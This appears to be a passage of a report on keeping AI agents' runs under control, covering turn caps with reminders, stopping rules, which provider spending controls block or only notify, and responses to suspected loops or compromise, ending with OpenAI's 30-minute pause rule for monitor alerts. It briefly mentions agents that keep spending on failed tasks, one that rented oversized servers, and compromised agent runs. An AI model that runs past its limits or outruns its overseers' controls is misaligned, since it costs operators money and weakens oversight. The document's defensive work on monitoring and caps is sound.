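Across the three models, 82% of the shortest runs succeeded, compared with 39% of the longest. Length is evidence of trouble, but an operator who ended every long run would lose many correct solutions. The difference probably reflects harder problems as well as wasted effort. These models date from 2025, and newer ones can work for much longer, so the turn counts behind the table are a poor guide to today's limits.

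Agents often don't recognize that a task is beyond them. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The increase was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2.

Telling an agent about its limit makes a large difference. Gao and Peng capped each model at the 75th percentile of its own turn counts and told the agent at every step how many turns remained. They estimated the effect of the same cap without reminders by counting every longer run as a failure. In another version, the agent started with the median number of turns and received one extension to the 75th percentile if it needed more.

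| Model | No limit | Cap with reminders | Cap without reminders | One extension, with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% solved, $585 | 71%, $447 | 63% | 70%, $387 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% solved, $408 | 65%, $129 | 54% | 64%, $98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% solved, $322 | 57%, $198 | 54% | 59%, $174 |

Compared with no limit, the extension method cut costs by 34% to 76% and changed the number of problems solved by between −5 and +1. Differences of a few problems in 100 could easily be chance. A tighter cap reduced the number solved much more. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was capped at the 25th percentile of its turn counts, it solved 26% of the problems, even with reminders.

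A stopping rule based on the work itself can do less damage. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, used recordings of finished runs to test a rule that ends a run once the agent's own tests have passed twice with no change to the code in between. In 386 new runs of Qwen3.6-27B, the rule saved 23% of the cost and lost 1.0 percentage point, though the data couldn't rule out a loss of more than 2 points. The rule doesn't suit Maria's flaky tests, because two passes from them prove little.

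*EET* (2026) uses experience from earlier tasks to end coding runs early. With GPT-5 mini, it cut the cost of one agent by 55% and another by 19%, and both solved more problems than before. That experience may also have helped the agents find solutions, so early stopping may not account for all of the improvement. These studies measured savings on ordinary work, not how much a cap saves on real runaways.

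### Which spending controls block

Model providers and cloud companies offer spending controls that look alike, but some stop requests and others only send a message.

| Control | At the limit | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud spend cap | Blocks | Requests in progress finish, and enforcement isn't instant |
| Google Cloud alerts-only budget | Notifies | Spending continues |
| Gemini API project cap | Blocks | Billing data can be about 10 minutes late, and agent sessions may exceed the cap |
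| Gemini API prepaid credit | Blocks | All keys on the billing account stop, though the balance can fall below zero |
| OpenAI project hard limit | Blocks | A small amount of extra use can get through |
| OpenAI spend alert | Notifies | Spending continues |
| Anthropic spend limit | Blocks | Requests return an error with the date when access resumes |

An OpenAI project can now have a hard limit that rejects requests, according to *Spend limits*. Project budgets once only sent alerts, as a user explains in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, so older advice about them can mislead. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes similar limits for an organization or a single workspace.

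Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says its caps use estimated list prices because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear. Each cap covers one service in one project for a calendar month. If an administrator lifts a cap to let a useful run finish, it won't trigger again that month unless someone also raises the amount.

The cap also doesn't stop charges for rented servers and storage. If an agent had rented oversized servers, as in the DN42 case, those charges would continue after the cap cut off its model.

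The cost of a delay depends on how fast the agent spends:

overrun ≈ spending rate × delay

Google's *Billing* gives a 10-minute delay for Gemini API project caps. That delay would allow an overrun of about $8,300 at the accounting agent's $830 a minute, or about $30 at the GetOnStack loop's $178 an hour. Customers pay for the overrun, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*.

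Software also has to handle the rejection correctly. OpenAI returns error 429 when a project reaches its hard limit, and many programs respond to that code by slowing down and trying again. A program that mistakes the hard limit for a temporary rate limit could keep retrying until the limit resets the following month. OpenAI also provides more specific codes, such as one for a project's spending limit, which programs can use to recognize when waiting a few seconds won't help.

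A prepaid balance limits spending only if it can run out. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) retells a Fortune story about Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing company Maxio. Jenkins had given an agent a wallet that charged a card another $1,000 whenever it was empty, so running out of money would not stop the agent. It spent about $1,000 over a weekend, and Jenkins learned of it at dinner.

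Google lets customers set a monthly limit on automatic refills, so the prepaid balance caps spending again. Anthropic similarly stops a subscriber's extra usage at a monthly spending limit, or when the balance runs out if automatic refills are off.

None of these controls limits a single run, so one loop can use up a project's monthly budget and stop everyone else's agents. The operator therefore needs a cap on each run in its own software, with the provider's limit as a backup in case that software fails.

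### Matching the response to the suspicion

Blocking everything is only one possible response. The right choice depends on whether the operator suspects a loop or a compromise.

| Response | Suspected loop | Suspected compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent down | Useful while somebody checks | Weak, because theft may take only a few calls |
| Ask for evidence of progress | Useful if the monitor can verify it | Unreliable, because an outsider may control the answer |
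| Remove risky permissions | Useful if the loop changes or buys things | Urgent, especially for uploads and stored passwords |
| Pause and save the state | A good default | Good for the investigation, but doesn't stop somebody using a stolen key elsewhere |
| End the run | Suitable when the task is impossible or the cap is reached | Suitable once the evidence is safe |
| Revoke credentials | Rarely necessary | Necessary if an outsider may have them |

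The request for evidence has to be specific. Yang and colleagues asked a coding agent whether to submit its work when its tests first passed. It agreed in 6% to 7% of 439 cases, and when it chose to continue, its code was already correct 61% to 72% of the time. The monitor would get more useful evidence by asking Maria's agent for a list of finished tests, which it can check against the test records.

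Removing permissions matters most when each repeated action changes something. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), software operations engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make a first mistake worse by acting on it again. If an agent keeps restarting a broken service, the operator can take away its permission to restart services but let it keep reading the logs.

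Revoking credentials can itself do damage. If 40 agents share an account, revoking its key stops all 40. The operator should also save the evidence. When OpenAI's staff shut down the compromised package service on July 5, they preserved its storage, which kept records that deletion would have destroyed.

Stopping halfway through a change can also leave a system worse off than either finishing or never starting. If an agent is moving customer records between databases and deletes each batch from the old one after copying it, stopping it halfway leaves neither database complete. Interrupting a payment is riskier still, because an agent that has sent the money but not recorded it may pay again when restarted. *Agent libOS* acknowledges this limit in its own accounting, where a later error in the records can't undo an action that has already affected the outside world.

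If an operator suspects a loop, they can usually let the current operation finish and pause the agent before the next one. Databases can also group changes so that all of them take effect or none do. A warning at 90% of the cap gives the agent a chance to save its work, and Gao and Peng's results suggest that agents use such warnings well. If the operator suspects a compromise, an immediate stop is often better, even if somebody has to repair the data afterward, because finishing the operation might complete a theft.

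### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed how staff handle alerts they are unsure about. Under the rule it published in August 2026, the most severe alerts page its safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They can also end the experiment.

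The rule makes a pause the default, so the agents stop if a question remains unresolved. This fits the threshold worked out earlier, since a pause usually does much less harm than a break-in. In the case Rein described, a run continued for two and a half hours after a person began reviewing it. A pause after 30 minutes would have stopped it two hours sooner.

Thirty minutes is still a long time for some failures. In that time, the accounting agent would have spent about $25,000, and the agents at Hugging Face made about 160 recorded actions per half hour on their busiest day. OpenAI also aims to page staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something, so the wait before the page and the response after it could together last an hour. Fast spending therefore needs an automatic cap, and staff need to respond more quickly to a stolen key.

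The rule also depends on staff responding when paged. OpenAI is building software to end evaluations when nobody responds within a short time, and tools to halt every evaluation of a certain type at once. OpenAI hasn't published how often the rule has led to a pause, or how many of those pauses interrupted harmless work.
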